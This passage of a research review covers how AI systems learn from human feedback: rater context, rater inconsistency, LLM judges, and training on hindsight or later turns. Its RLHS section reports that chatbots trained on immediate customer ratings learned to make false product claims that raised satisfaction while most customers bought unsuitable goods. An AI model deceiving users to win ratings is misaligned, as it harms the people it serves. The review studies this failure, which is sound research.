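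The preview had a clearer effect on how the robots behaved. Jiang and colleagues counted unnecessary recoveries, in which a robot backs off or tries again although nothing has gone wrong. Success rates don't capture these, because the run can still succeed. In 120 successful runs, robots that imitated corrections made without the preview did this 214 times, compared with 21 times for robots that imitated corrections made with it. An operator who steps in after an error has to demonstrate the recovery along with the task, and the robot learns both.

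### Whose purposes a correction serves

These experiments involve very few teachers. One of COACH's inventors trained its robot. Teegavarapu and colleagues had eight people in their analysis, four in their simulated comparison of methods and one supervisor for the three tasks on their one-armed robot. All eight people in the analysis made clumsy takeovers, which makes that finding more credible than its sample size suggests. But all eight were familiar with remote control. A new owner might take over earlier, later or much more roughly, and Singh and colleagues warn that a gate trained on one operator's timing may not suit another's.

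A correction also doesn't show the reason for it. PHIL treats a plan as bad if the operator keeps hold of the controls, but she may keep hold because she is halfway through a movement and hasn't looked at the latest plan. The same problem arose with the fitness instructor who taught a robot coach, since some of the suggestions he rejected may have been good. The ambiguity can be worse with a physical robot. An operator might steer a gripper away from a mug because it is too close to the edge of the table, because it is full of hot tea, or because its owner doesn't like other people touching it. The recorded movement is the same in each case, so the robot can't tell whether to avoid table edges, hot drinks or that particular mug.

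The tasks in these studies avoid much of this problem because anyone can see whether the bread is in the toaster. Success is therefore easy to measure, and any competent operator can stand in for the user. For the same reason, the experiments provide little evidence about tasks in which people want different things. An operator watching through a camera could see that the mug was near the edge and might notice the steam, but she would know about the owner only if somebody in the house had told her.

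## Experiments on raters: what changes when they are told the context

Language-model replies are convenient for testing whether context helps raters, because researchers can show the replies to one group with a description of the user and to another group without one. Context does help, but less than one might expect, partly because people often disagree with their own earlier judgements.

### Context as a list of questions and answers

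Malaviya and colleagues tested the remedy on the 1,881 benchmark queries that, like the coffee question, needed further context. They presented the context as follow-up questions with answers. For somebody baking a pumpkin pie for the first time, the questions covered diet, the number of servings and the time available. Language models proposed the questions and several possible answers to each, and GPT-4o then chose one answer per question so that the answers described a consistent user. Queries had about nine follow-up questions on average.

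Malaviya and colleagues compared three settings. In the standard one, neither the models that wrote the replies nor the judges had the context. In the second, only the judges had it. In the third, the models had it too and could adapt their replies. The experiment used 100 queries and three pairs of models, with three raters for each combination of query, model pair and setting, which gave 2,700 human ratings. Panels of five language models also judged the replies.

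Raters who were given the context checked whether each reply respected each of the user's answers before giving an overall preference. This gave them a checklist as well as the context, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

Agreement here means the average share of judges who sided with the majority, so a two-to-one split counts as 67%. Among people, agreement was 66% to 71% without context, depending on the pair of models, and 71% to 76% with it. Malaviya and colleagues summarise the gains as about 3 to 5 points for people and 3 to 10 for model judges, though the largest gains were about 9 and 11 points respectively. All six gains for model judges were statistically significant. Of the six for people, only the 9-point gain was, which came from comparing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Llama 3.1 405B when those two models also had the context. The model judges covered far more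 queries, which makes small gains easier to detect.

Three people who chose at random, calling a tie one time in ten, would score about 69% on this measure, so the raters may have done little better than chance without context. The models in each pair were ranked next to each other on a public leaderboard, so many of their replies were probably about equally good.

### Which rankings changed

The table shows how often each model won, as a percentage of the queries on which the judges reached a majority. The remainder were ties.

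| Judges and models compared | Nobody had the context | Only the judges had it | Judges and models had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: GPT-4o against Gemini 1.5 Flash | 40–49 | 41–51 | 53–33 |
| People: Claude 3.5 Sonnet against Llama 3.1 405B | 59–38 | 46–36 | 56–24 |
| People: Gemma 2 27B against Jamba 1.5 Large | 39–54 | 37–50 | 49–34 |
| Model judges: GPT-4o against Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39–53 | 54–46 | 68–32 |
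| Model judges: Claude 3.5 Sonnet against Llama 3.1 405B | 47–47 | 45–55 | 75–24 |
| Model judges: Gemma 2 27B against Jamba 1.5 Large | 55–39 | 47–53 | 64–36 |

Telling only the human raters about the user never changed which model won. The ranking reversed for two of the three pairs, but only when the models also had the context and wrote different replies. This is evidence that some models adapt to a user more skilfully than others, and weaker evidence that uninformed raters pick the wrong winner. When the judges were models, giving the context only to them changed the leader in all three pairs, although one pair was nearly tied without it.

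Malaviya and colleagues mark statistical significance for agreement but not for win rates. The percentages for GPT-4o correspond to 33 wins and 40 losses without context, and 48 wins and 30 losses when everybody had it. Its share of the decided cases rose from 45% to 62%, or about two standard errors. The change for Gemma was about the same size, so neither reversal is secure.

For Claude and Llama, when only the raters had the context, people called a tie 18% of the time, up from 4%, while model judges did so less than 1% of the time, down from 6%. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that people see little difference between two replies that both suit the user, whereas model judges check the constraints one by one and magnify small differences. If so, some of the extra agreement among model judges comes from checking the same constraints in the same way.

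Judges who had the context cited style or length less often when explaining their choices, and relevance and correctness more often. The shift was 5 to 7 percentage points, measured by having a language model sort the explanations.

Giving only the judges the context can also show which users a default reply suits. When Gemini 1.5 Pro judged GPT-4o's default replies for different kinds of users, it rated them most relevant to Western, better-off, and young or middle-aged people. In a small sample, human ratings correlated moderately with Gemini's for age (0.65) and culture (0.53) but only weakly for income (0.28). Malaviya and colleagues therefore treat the pattern as a possible bias that needs more human ratings to confirm.

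All the users in this experiment were invented, and all the models date from 2024. Nine questions and answers provide much more context than most people would volunteer. A rater who reads that the user has hypertension still needs to know how coffee affects blood pressure.

### Guessing the context and judging within it

A reward model can go wrong either by assuming the wrong user or by misjudging what the right user would want. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, separated the two. Let g(c) be how much better one reply is than another for a user in context c, and ĝ(c) the reward model's estimate of that gap. If the model assumes some other context c′, then

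|g(c) − ĝ(c′)| ≤ |g(c) − ĝ(c)| + |ĝ(c) − ĝ(c′)|

The left side is the total error. On the right, the first term is the error that would remain if the model were given the true context, and the second is how much its estimate changes because it uses the wrong one. Suppose a cautious reply about coffee is 2.0 points better than a cheerful one for a user with hypertension. The model would estimate a difference of 1.5 if it were given the hypertension diagnosis, but it estimates −1.0 because it treats the user as healthy. The total error is 3.0, of which 0.5 would remain even with the true context and 2.5 comes from the wrong assumption.

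A more detailed context makes replies easier to judge but is itself harder to guess from the question. In the extreme case, the context could be "the better reply is B". Judging would then be trivial, but inferring the context would be as hard as writing the answer. Pitis and colleagues expect that moderately detailed descriptions, which apply to many questions, are a good compromise. They suggest that developers spend some of their annotation budget on describing the context instead of ranking more replies to vague prompts.

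Giving reward models context helps only if they use it. To test whether they do, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 20,000 examples in matched pairs, where changing the context reversed which of two replies was better. A model that doesn't see the context can therefore score at most 50%. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The reply about vitamins and history is better for a student in a nutrition class, while the one about restaurant sales is better for a student entering a business competition. People who checked 100 examples of each type agreed with the labels at least 95% of the time.

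Existing models chose correctly in 68% to 93% of cases when the context was a one-sentence criterion, but in 63% to 81% when it was a description of the user's situation. Inferring what a situation implied was therefore harder for them than applying a stated criterion. Training on the new data raised a small reward model's accuracy from 87% to 98% on criteria and from 75% to 96% on situations. On another group's dataset of context-dependent preferences, its accuracy rose from 68% to 79%.

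Another test showed that models could disregard context altogether. Pitis and colleagues told them to rate bad replies higher, so a model that followed the instruction should have disagreed with the original preferences most of the time. An 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 still agreed with those preferences in 70% of cases on one dataset and 86% on another. GPT-4 Turbo agreed in 39% and 31%, so even the stronger model followed the instruction only partly.

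Results on real votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous models, suggest that guessing the context is harder than applying it. Pitis and colleagues' reward model, which was good at applying context, predicted 77% of the votes without context and only 78% with a context that GPT-4 had guessed from the prompt and the two replies. When GPT-4 was also shown the person's choice before describing the context, the figure rose to 91%. That number is inflated, since a description written with knowledge of the answer can reveal that answer.

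A developer could instead infer the context from a user's earlier choices. For five invented users, the same reward model's accuracy averaged 53% with no profile, 76% with a profile that GPT-4 inferred from 32 comparisons, and 80% with the true profile. GPT-4 had produced all these preferences by applying a fixed profile, so real users are probably less predictable.

### Real users and their memories

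*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a similar test with real people. Participants extracted a profile and about 100 recent queries from their own ChatGPT accounts and added events from the past month. A language model then answered selected queries twice, once with nine relevant items from the person's memories and once with none, and the person chose the reply they preferred. The final data contained 821 judgements from 87 people.

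When the model had ordinary instructions about using memories, people preferred the personalised reply in 39% of cases and the other reply in 42%. When the instructions encouraged it to use personal details wherever possible, the figures were 35% and 49%. The researchers had selected queries for which the memories made a large difference to the reply, so these percentages don't describe everyday use.

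They then tested automatic judges on the 291 comparisons in which people had a strong preference. Always choosing the reply without memories would have been right 55.0% of the time. GPT-5.2, which was given the memories, was right 58.1% of the time. A reward model from the Skywork series was right 58.8% of the time without the memories and 52.9% with them. The difference is about 17 comparisons, which is weak evidence that the memories reduced accuracy, but they clearly didn't produce the large gains that Pitis and colleagues saw on synthetic data.

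The memories did affect the Skywork model's choices. With them, it chose the personalised reply 81% of the time, whereas people chose it 45% of the time. It seems to have rewarded replies for mentioning the user's life even when the user found this unhelpful. In the earlier experiments, the context was a set of requirements that a good reply had to meet. A real person's memories, however, include many facts irrelevant to the question, so a judge has to decide which ones matter.

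### Why informed raters still disagree

Raters sometimes disagree about what a good reply looks like. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied comparisons on which several raters disagreed. They sorted the causes into ten categories and found that most disagreements came from underspecified tasks or from the style of the replies. Some raters disagreed about length or format, and others about whether the assistant should have refused or which of two refusals was better.

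The researchers built the categories in *Diverging Preferences* by reading 100 disagreements from each of two datasets. Three of them then labelled 50 more from each to see whether they agreed. They inferred the causes of the disagreements from the prompts and replies. If two raters disagreed about replies of different lengths because one rater had misread a sentence, the researchers could not have detected that. The categories show which kinds of reply tend to divide people, but are less reliable as explanations of individual choices.

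Context could settle some of these disagreements, such as those about length when the user has asked for a short answer. But standard reward models learn to favour one reply decisively even where people are divided, as Zhang and colleagues found, and so do language models that act as judges. This illustrates in practice the result that pooled comparisons amount to a Borda vote. If most raters prefer long answers, a developer who trains on that preference gets an assistant that gives everyone overlong answers.

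### When people disagree with themselves

Explaining disagreement by different needs assumes that each rater has a definite preference. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) questions this assumption. It draws on Philip Converse's 1964 research on public opinion, in which people who answered the same political question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. Political scientists use the term non-attitudes for answers that people give only because they were asked, without having an opinion. In other cases, people form a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

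Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM, a dataset in which people score replies during conversations, for non-attitudes and preferences formed on the spot. They found 44 cases in which a person had scored the same reply to the same prompt from the same model at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes and 14 as preferences formed on the spot. They attributed most of the rest to mistakes, such as a high score for a reply that merely repeated the prompt.

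These proportions describe only the inconsistent ratings, since the researchers left out people who had given the same score twice. The classification also relied on the researchers' own judgment. They classified all 18 greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes because they could think of no preference that would explain the scores.

Inconsistent ratings can also be a sign of hidden context, not only of a missing preference. The 44 cases matched on the prompt, the reply and the model, but not on everything else the person had seen. Someone might give a plain greeting 100 at the start of a conversation and 10 after an assistant has twice failed to answer a question. The virtual dog's trainers also scored the same step differently depending on its history, but that doesn't mean they had no view about the dog.

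The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains 100 people's ratings of how harmful prompts are. Ghafouri and colleagues compared three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent except in wording. In 17% of cases, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave a rating of 100 to a request to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while "ignoring alarms", and 0 to a request to raise the reactor's power while suppressing its automatic shutdown.

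In two of the pairs, individual changes almost cancelled out, and the average ratings differed by about one point or less. In the reactor pair, the averages differed by 15 points because the wording moved people in the same direction on the whole. Averaging over more raters would therefore remove the effect of wording in the first two pairs but not in the third. Unlike carelessness, a shared reaction to wording can make a reward model learn the wrong thing however many ratings a developer collects.

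### What the 18.6% figure measures

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing highly inconsistent raters reverses the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. This figure doesn't come from repeated judgements. For each person and each theme, such as privacy or self-harm, they calculated

inconsistency = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / variance expected from a random selection of the same person's ratings

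A person who rates prompts on the same theme very differently gets a high inconsistency value, even if the prompts differ in how harmful they are. Suppose a rater gives five privacy prompts scores of 5, 10, 50, 90 and 95, a variance of 1,450, because they range from an innocent question to a request for help with stalking. Another rater scores all five between 85 and 95, with a variance of 10. If a random selection of either person's ratings has a variance of 1,000, dividing by it gives the first rater an inconsistency of 1.45 and the second 0.01, although the first may have read the prompts more carefully.

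The more consistent half of the raters also gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards permissiveness among inconsistent raters. It could equally mean that the measure selects strict raters, who rate nearly everything on a sensitive theme near the top of the scale. Keeping only those raters would change some majority verdicts from harmless to harmful.

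The size of the effect is uncertain too. In a simulation with five raters per prompt, 17 verdicts changed when only the less inconsistent half voted, and 11 changed when only the more inconsistent half did. If the 18.6% refers to the first group alone, there were about 91 prompts. If it combines both groups, there were about 150, and removing the more inconsistent half changed only about 11% of verdicts. Either way, the choice of raters affects the labels, which matters when developers use five or fewer people per prompt. But the result doesn't show that the excluded people had no preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether excluding them would produce a better reward model.

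### Judging the same pair three days later

A cleaner test is to ask people the same question again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged 75 pairs of replies a second time after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same reply in 51 cases (68%). They chose the same reply again in 34 of the 46 cases where their first preference had been strong (74%) and 17 of the 29 where it had been slight (59%).

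Ten people are too few for a precise estimate. Treating the 75 judgements as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 57% to 77%, but the true uncertainty is larger because each person made several judgements. Some of the 24 changes may also have been to "about the same", which isn't a reversal.

Leaving ties aside, two situations could produce 68%. People might lean towards one reply in every pair and choose it 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Or they might have a firm preference in 36% of pairs and choose at random in the other 64%, since 0.36 + 0.64/2 = 0.68. Only the second would justify saying that most of the judgements expressed no preference. A third round of judgements wouldn't distinguish the two, because in both cases people would choose the same reply all three times in 52% of pairs. A fourth round would help, because people's choices would split evenly in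 15% of pairs in the first case and 24% in the second.

If people have weak but real preferences, their noisy choices still carry information, and collecting more judgements per pair will reveal it. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that it can be defensible to train on a choice somebody makes 75% of the time. If people have no preference, more judgements will only confirm that the replies are equally good, and a reward model should learn to score them equally. The developer doesn't need to discard the data in either case.

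Two raters with identical leanings would agree only 68% of the time if each were as unstable as the raters in this test. Pitis and colleagues cite agreement between raters of about 65% on ordinary comparisons. The tasks are different, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but much of what looks like a conflict between two people's needs may be variation within each person.

Developers could check whether raters are consistent by repeating a few items. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. On a task that costs $5,000, repeating 5% would add $250. Instructions that leave the rater's role unclear can cause a problem that repetition wouldn't catch. A rater might always take "helpful" to mean informative when the developer meant comforting, and so consistently answer a different question from the one the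 developer intended.

### Whether a model can stand in for the user

Asking a language model to stand in for the user would be cheaper than recruiting the user. Privacy is a hard test of this approach because people differ in what they are willing to reveal. In *User Perceptions vs. Proxy LLM Judges*, Wu, Kaushik and colleagues (2026) had 94 people and five language models evaluate how helpful replies were and how well they protected privacy. The replies came from 90 scenarios involving private information, such as drafting an email that draws on health records. The models agreed closely with one another even though the people agreed little, and each model's evaluations correlated poorly with people's.

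In this case, agreement among the model judges was a sign that they shared an outlook, although developers sometimes treat such agreement as a sign that the judgement is sound. The same caution applies to the gains in agreement that Malaviya and colleagues found among model judges.

However, no single judgement can match everyone's when people disagree. Suppose each person's rating is a shared opinion plus an independent personal part, and any two people's ratings have a correlation of 0.2. Even a model that predicted the shared opinion perfectly would correlate at only √0.2, or about 0.45, with any one person's ratings. Low correlation with individuals therefore doesn't prove that a model predicts the average badly. The participants also judged prepared scenarios, so they too were partly imagining somebody else's secrets.

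*LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?* (2025) is more favourable to models. It compared 13 models with 677 people and concluded that models show promise for evaluating privacy in text, but that capturing a general notion of privacy can be very different from representing individual opinions. This is fairly consistent with the results of Wu and colleagues. A model may judge reasonably well what people in general consider private, but judge poorly whether a particular user minds.

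Giving the model a description of the user doesn't fully solve the problem. In *PrivacySIM* (2026), researchers had models predict people's privacy decisions from facts about them. People's stated attitudes to privacy weren't always the best guide to their behaviour. The researchers conclude that simulated users should supplement studies of real people and can't fully replace them.

A model predicts users' preferences better when it learns from their own judgements. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had a language model score each pair of replies on about a dozen features, then fitted the weight of each feature to people's choices. The fitted model predicted 73% of strong preferences among people whose data it had not used, compared with 58% for GPT-5.2 judging directly. GPT-5.2 reached only 60% when given the list of features without the weights, so it had more difficulty weighing the features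 as people do than identifying them. The two largest weights were for headings and length, so the fitted model may have learned which replies look thorough as well as which uses of memories people like.

### What recruited raters can do better

Users know their own needs, but they may be unable to check an answer. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons of answers to scientific questions judged by 102 researchers, and 169 more judged by annotators with doctoral-level training. The human judges could open the cited sources, but the four language models tested could not.

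With length and content held constant, the researchers favoured answers that drew on a wider range of sources but had fewer citations overall. All four models favoured a wide range of sources more strongly than people did. For a typical difference in range between two answers, the effect was 5 to 8 percentage points for the models and 2 points for people. In the smaller dataset, the experts also marked answers down when the in-text citations didn't match the reference list.

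These statistical associations are modest, and the analysis doesn't show how often the experts opened a source. Hou and colleagues also didn't compare experts with ordinary users. But the experts could at least have discovered that a reference didn't support the claim. A model judge without access to the source can only reward an answer for appearing well supported, so it is in much the same position as the people who approved of a robot hand that only appeared to hold an object.

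Recruited raters also have less reason than users do to reward flattery. A stranger judging the reply about coffee has nothing to gain from hearing that five cups a day are fine, and a rater who didn't write the poem won't be hurt by criticism of it. None of these experiments measured that advantage. It should be largest when the user wants a particular answer, but smaller if the rater wants the same one, as another coffee drinker might.

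The case for outside judges is clearest when a request could harm other people. One prompt in PluriHarms asks how to gain a child's trust online. Someone who asks this may rate a detailed answer highly, and the child cannot rate it. Other people have to judge such replies, and they can do so without knowing much about the person who asked. The reactor prompts are a reason to show these judges the request in more than one wording.

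## Training experiments with richer and better-targeted feedback

Giving raters more context is worth the effort only if systems trained on their judgements behave better. Researchers have tested this by training systems on judgements made after the outcome, on how a conversation later went, on answers to carefully chosen questions, and on people's reasons. In most of these experiments, a program simulated the person during training, and real people took part only in testing the trained system, if at all.

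### Judging after the outcome

Suppose a customer asks an online shop's chatbot for a television with 8K resolution, and the shop has none. The chatbot can admit this and lose the sale, or it can make a sale by falsely claiming that one of the televisions has 8K resolution. At the end of the conversation, a customer who believes the claim will probably rate the chatbot higher than one who leaves with nothing.

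Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained language models in a simulated version of this situation. They distinguish foresight value, which is how well the customer expects a decision to turn out, from hindsight value, which is how well it turns out according to a separate prediction. In simplified form, for a purchase a,

foresight value = Σ_s b(s) U(s, a)

hindsight value = Σ_s P(s) U(s, a)

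Here s is a possible state of the world, such as the television having 8K resolution, and U(s, a) is what the purchase is worth to the customer in that state. The customer's belief, b(s), depends on what the chatbot said. P(s) comes from a world model, a program that can simulate what happens after the purchase without reading the conversation.

Suppose a suitable television is worth 1 to the customer, an unsuitable one −1, and no purchase 0. If the false claim leaves the customer 90% sure that the television is suitable, the purchase has a foresight value of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so lying gets a higher reward than honesty, which gets 0. A world model with the correct specifications gives the purchase a hindsight value of −1. Even a poor model that assigns a 20% probability to 8K resolution gives it a value of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so honesty still gets the higher reward.

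This protection disappears if the world model reads the conversation, because it may treat the chatbot's claim as true and simulate a satisfied customer. Even without reading the conversation, the world model could wrongly give a television more than a 50% chance of being suitable, and training would then reward the chatbot for selling it.

The simulated marketplace had ten kinds of product. In each conversation, the chatbot had a table with the prices and eight features of three products, though some entries were marked as not specified. The customer couldn't see the features and had one absolute requirement. Liang and colleagues scored each decision as follows:

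- 0 if the customer bought nothing
- −1 if the product didn't meet the requirement
- otherwise, the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid

A customer who pays $1,000 when a suitable product costs $800 therefore scores 800/1,000 = 0.8.

The large language model Llama 3.1 70B simulated the customers. It compared conversations with two shops and chose the better service, either right after the conversations or after being told whether each purchase met the requirement. Liang and colleagues used 10,000 comparisons to train a smaller model, Llama 2 7B. They tried PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a reward model, and DPO, which fits the policy directly to the comparisons. The table gives average scores after training, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

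| Algorithm | When the simulated customer judged | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Straight after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After learning the outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Straight after the conversation | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After learning the outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Under ordinary RLHF, satisfaction rose during training while utility fell. By the end, the average rating was equivalent to 4.9 out of 5. Each unsuitable purchase lowers utility by 1 and nothing else lowers it, so the average utility of −0.71 means at least 71% of customers bought something that lacked the feature they needed. Those customers would have done better to buy nothing. Under the rating scale, customers were supposed to reward accurate information, but they had no way to check it.

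When Liang and colleagues simulated outcomes with the small assistant's own model instead of the large world model, PPO's utility score fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. Both scores are far above −0.71, which fits the argument that an inaccurate world model can still remove the reward for lying.

Training in the shop also affected answers on other subjects. On a set of tests for fabricated information, Llama 3 8B scored 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate judgements and 0.50 after training with hindsight. A measure of sycophancy changed much less.

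### Real shoppers and the limits of hindsight

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with one of two versions of Llama 3 8B. The participants chose questions from a short menu, read answers the model had written in advance, and decided whether to buy. They rated the service, found out whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated the service again. Buyers could then return the product.

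| Measure | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained on judgements after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, measured by returns | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost the same, so a company that looked only at them would have had no reason to prefer the assistant that served its customers much better. With about 100 people per assistant, the difference in utility is more than five standard errors. However, the participants saw only ten shopping scenarios, spent no money of their own and finished in about five minutes. Their only source of information was the chatbot, whereas a real customer could look up the specifications.

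These people tested the assistants but did not supply the training data. Separately, Liang and colleagues asked 30 people about each of ten scenarios, and the majority preferred the same shop as the language model every time. Ten matches out of ten are still compatible with a true agreement rate as low as 74%, and the majority choice does not show how many individuals disagreed.

Learning how a purchase turned out doesn't show what the alternatives would have been. In one conversation, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the assistant trained with hindsight mentioned only the $950 model. The customer bought it and the racks were adjustable, so they had no reason to complain, although the purchase scores only 770/950, or 0.81. Liang and colleagues also trained with full information about the outcome, which can expose such omissions,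 but real customers seldom have that information.

Some outcomes also take too long to appear. In Liang and colleagues' model, each step counts for γ times as much as the one before, so the share of the total weight that lies more than N steps ahead is γ^(N+1). If a step is a day and γ is 0.99, 73% of the weight still lies ahead after a judge has waited 30 days, and 2.5% after a year. Unlike a television's resolution, the effects of advice about diet or savings aren't obvious on the first day.

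Hindsight comparisons also handle rare disasters poorly, because they still record only which result was better, not by how much. For example, a chatbot might recommend a cheap seller that saves 95% of customers $20 each but never delivers to the other 5%, who lose $1,000 each. After the outcome, 95% of customers will prefer this recommendation to a reliable shop, although it costs the average customer $31. Someone who knew the seller's record could give better feedback before the purchase than most customers could give afterwards.

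### Judging a reply by where the conversation goes

Customers in the simulated shop had judged entire conversations, but this didn't protect them from a false claim. Seeing the whole conversation does help raters judge clarifying questions. A clarifying question looks unhelpful to a rater who sees only that reply, because its benefit comes later, when the user answers it.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, therefore reward a reply for its expected effect on the rest of the conversation:

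reward(m) = E[R(conversation so far + m + later turns)]

Here m is the reply, E is an average over possible continuations, and R scores the resulting conversation. R has three parts: success at the task, a penalty of up to 1 for the amount of text in the conversation, and a language model's score for how well the assistant interacts with the user.

To estimate this average, the assistant writes a candidate reply, and another language model continues the conversation as the user. The simulated user has a goal that the assistant can't see, such as producing a particular article, and is told to match the style of the user's earlier messages. The simulation usually stops after a few turns to save computing time. Training then favours the replies that led to better conversations.

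One simulated user wanted a function that splits a text file into words. The untrained model, Llama 3.1 8B, immediately wrote code that also converted the text to lower case and removed common words, which the user had not asked for. The trained version first asked what the user wanted. A model judge rated the code as more helpful, but the forward-looking reward was much higher for the question.

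The table compares the untrained model, a version instructed to ask questions, and a version trained by DPO on simulated conversations.

| Simulated task | Untrained | Told to ask questions | Trained on later turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing: similarity to the target article | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programming: working solutions | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics: correct answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

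Wu and colleagues report an average improvement of 18.5% over the best alternative, but this is a relative figure. In mathematics, for example, correct answers rose from 25 to about 33 out of 200. A model judge also rated the assistants 46% more interactive, which is less informative because training had rewarded interactivity directly.

In the user study, 201 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk each wrote a blog post, story or personal statement with one of the three assistants, over at least eight turns. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM. People also spent 10.4% less time with it than with the untrained model and 15.6% less than with the model told to ask questions, so the extra questions seem to have saved more time than they took. Among CollabLLM's users, 57% rated their finished document a 9 or 10, compared with 39% of the untrained model's users. If the groups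 were about equal in size, that difference is roughly two standard errors.

People liked the trained assistant, but these results don't establish that looking ahead was the reason. None of the participants used an assistant trained in the same way but on single replies. Wu and colleagues made that comparison only with simulated users on the writing task, where the forward-looking reward did better. The participants also rated their documents immediately, before anyone else had read them.

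Asking questions has a downside when the request is already clear. Wu and colleagues took a model trained only on the programming task and tested it on questions about short texts, some of them ambiguous.

| Model | Asked for clarification when the question was ambiguous | Answered directly when the question was clear |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 16% | 90% |
| CollabLLM | 53% | 72% |

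CollabLLM asked a needless question in 28% of the clear cases, compared with about 10% for the untrained model. If needless questions and missed ambiguities are equally bad, CollabLLM does better than the untrained model only when more than about a third of user requests are ambiguous. Just over half of Malaviya and colleagues' benchmark queries needed more context, which would put them above that threshold, but a service that mostly receives clear requests might fall below it. One participant in the writing study complained about having to repeat information.

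### Choosing a question the user can answer

An assistant can also learn more from each question by choosing it well. Dorsa Sadigh's group at Stanford has studied this with robots that ask people to compare two possible movements. In Stanford News' *Stanford researchers teach robots what humans want*, Sadigh says that a preference gives "at most, one bit" of information, but is more accurate than a demonstration. Her group therefore had people demonstrate a task first and then answer questions about how the robot should do it. About 80% of people preferred the resulting behaviour to that of a robot trained on demonstrations alone.

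But some of the questions confused people, because the two movements looked the same or the difference seemed irrelevant. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) explains how a reasonable-looking method can produce such questions. Suppose a robot wants to know how fast it should reach for a plate, and every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second seems equally likely to be right. Comparing 4.9 with 5.1 metres per second would halve the possibilities, but nobody can tell those speeds apart.

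Their robot scores a movement by adding up features that the designers have chosen, such as speed and distance from obstacles, each multiplied by a weight. It starts with many possible sets of weights, ω, and each answer makes some of them more probable. To choose the next question, Q, it maximises the information gain:

I = H(answer | Q) − E_ω[H(answer | ω, Q)]

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term measures how unsure the robot is about what the person will say. The second measures how unsure the person would be of their answer, averaged over the sets of weights the robot considers possible. A good question therefore has an answer that the robot can't predict but the person can give easily.

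For example, a robot might assign a 50% probability to its user caring only about speed and 50% to its user caring only about keeping away from a vase.

| Choice the robot offers | Robot's uncertainty | Person's uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fast route far from the vase, or a slow one close to it | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| A fast route close to the vase, or a slow one far from it | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
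| The same choice, if the person picks the route they want only 80% of the time | 1 bit | 0.72 bits | 0.28 bits |
| Two routes that look identical | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

Both kinds of user would give the same answer to the first question, so the robot would learn nothing by asking it. They would give opposite answers to the second, so the answer would show which kind of user the robot has. The older method, volume removal, is based only on the robot's uncertainty, so it gives a choice between identical routes the same top score as a choice that reveals the kind of user.

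The 80% figure is realistic, since it would account for how consistently people judged the same pairs of replies three days apart. At that level, each answer carries a little over a quarter of a bit, so a developer needs several answers to learn as much as one reliable answer would tell them.

Bıyık and colleagues also derive a rule for when to stop asking questions. They score each question by subtracting the burden of answering it from the information gain, and the robot stops when even the best remaining question scores below zero. If the burden on the user is equivalent to 0.3 bits, the robot should ask the question worth 1 bit but not the one worth 0.28.

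Bıyık and colleagues tested the method with 15 people on simulated driving and object-tossing tasks, and with 12 people on a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions chosen by information gain and 15 chosen by volume removal, in random order. In all three settings, people found the information-gain questions easier. In the two simulations, they also preferred the behaviour learned from those questions. The researchers didn't compare learned behaviours on the real robot, because calculating the best movement would have taken too much computing.

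This evidence comes directly from the people whose preferences the robot was learning, though there were few of them. Before the questions began, participants had ranked the features in plain language to help them answer consistently, so ordinary users might be less reliable. The method also finds weights only for features the designers thought to include. If a mug's owner doesn't want other people to touch it and ownership isn't a feature, no choice of movements will reveal that preference.

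### Choosing where and how to ask

Comparisons aren't always the best format of feedback. A robot might learn more from a correction near a fragile object and need only a yes or no elsewhere. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) describes a method that chooses both the situation to ask about and the form of the question. The robot already knows its task but not which side effects people mind.

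The robot first groups similar situations, such as those with a vase on carpet and those with a vase on a hard floor. It then asks more often about groups in which earlier feedback contradicted its predictions. To choose a format f, it maximises

ψ(f) / (V_f · C(f)) + √(log t / (n_f + ε))

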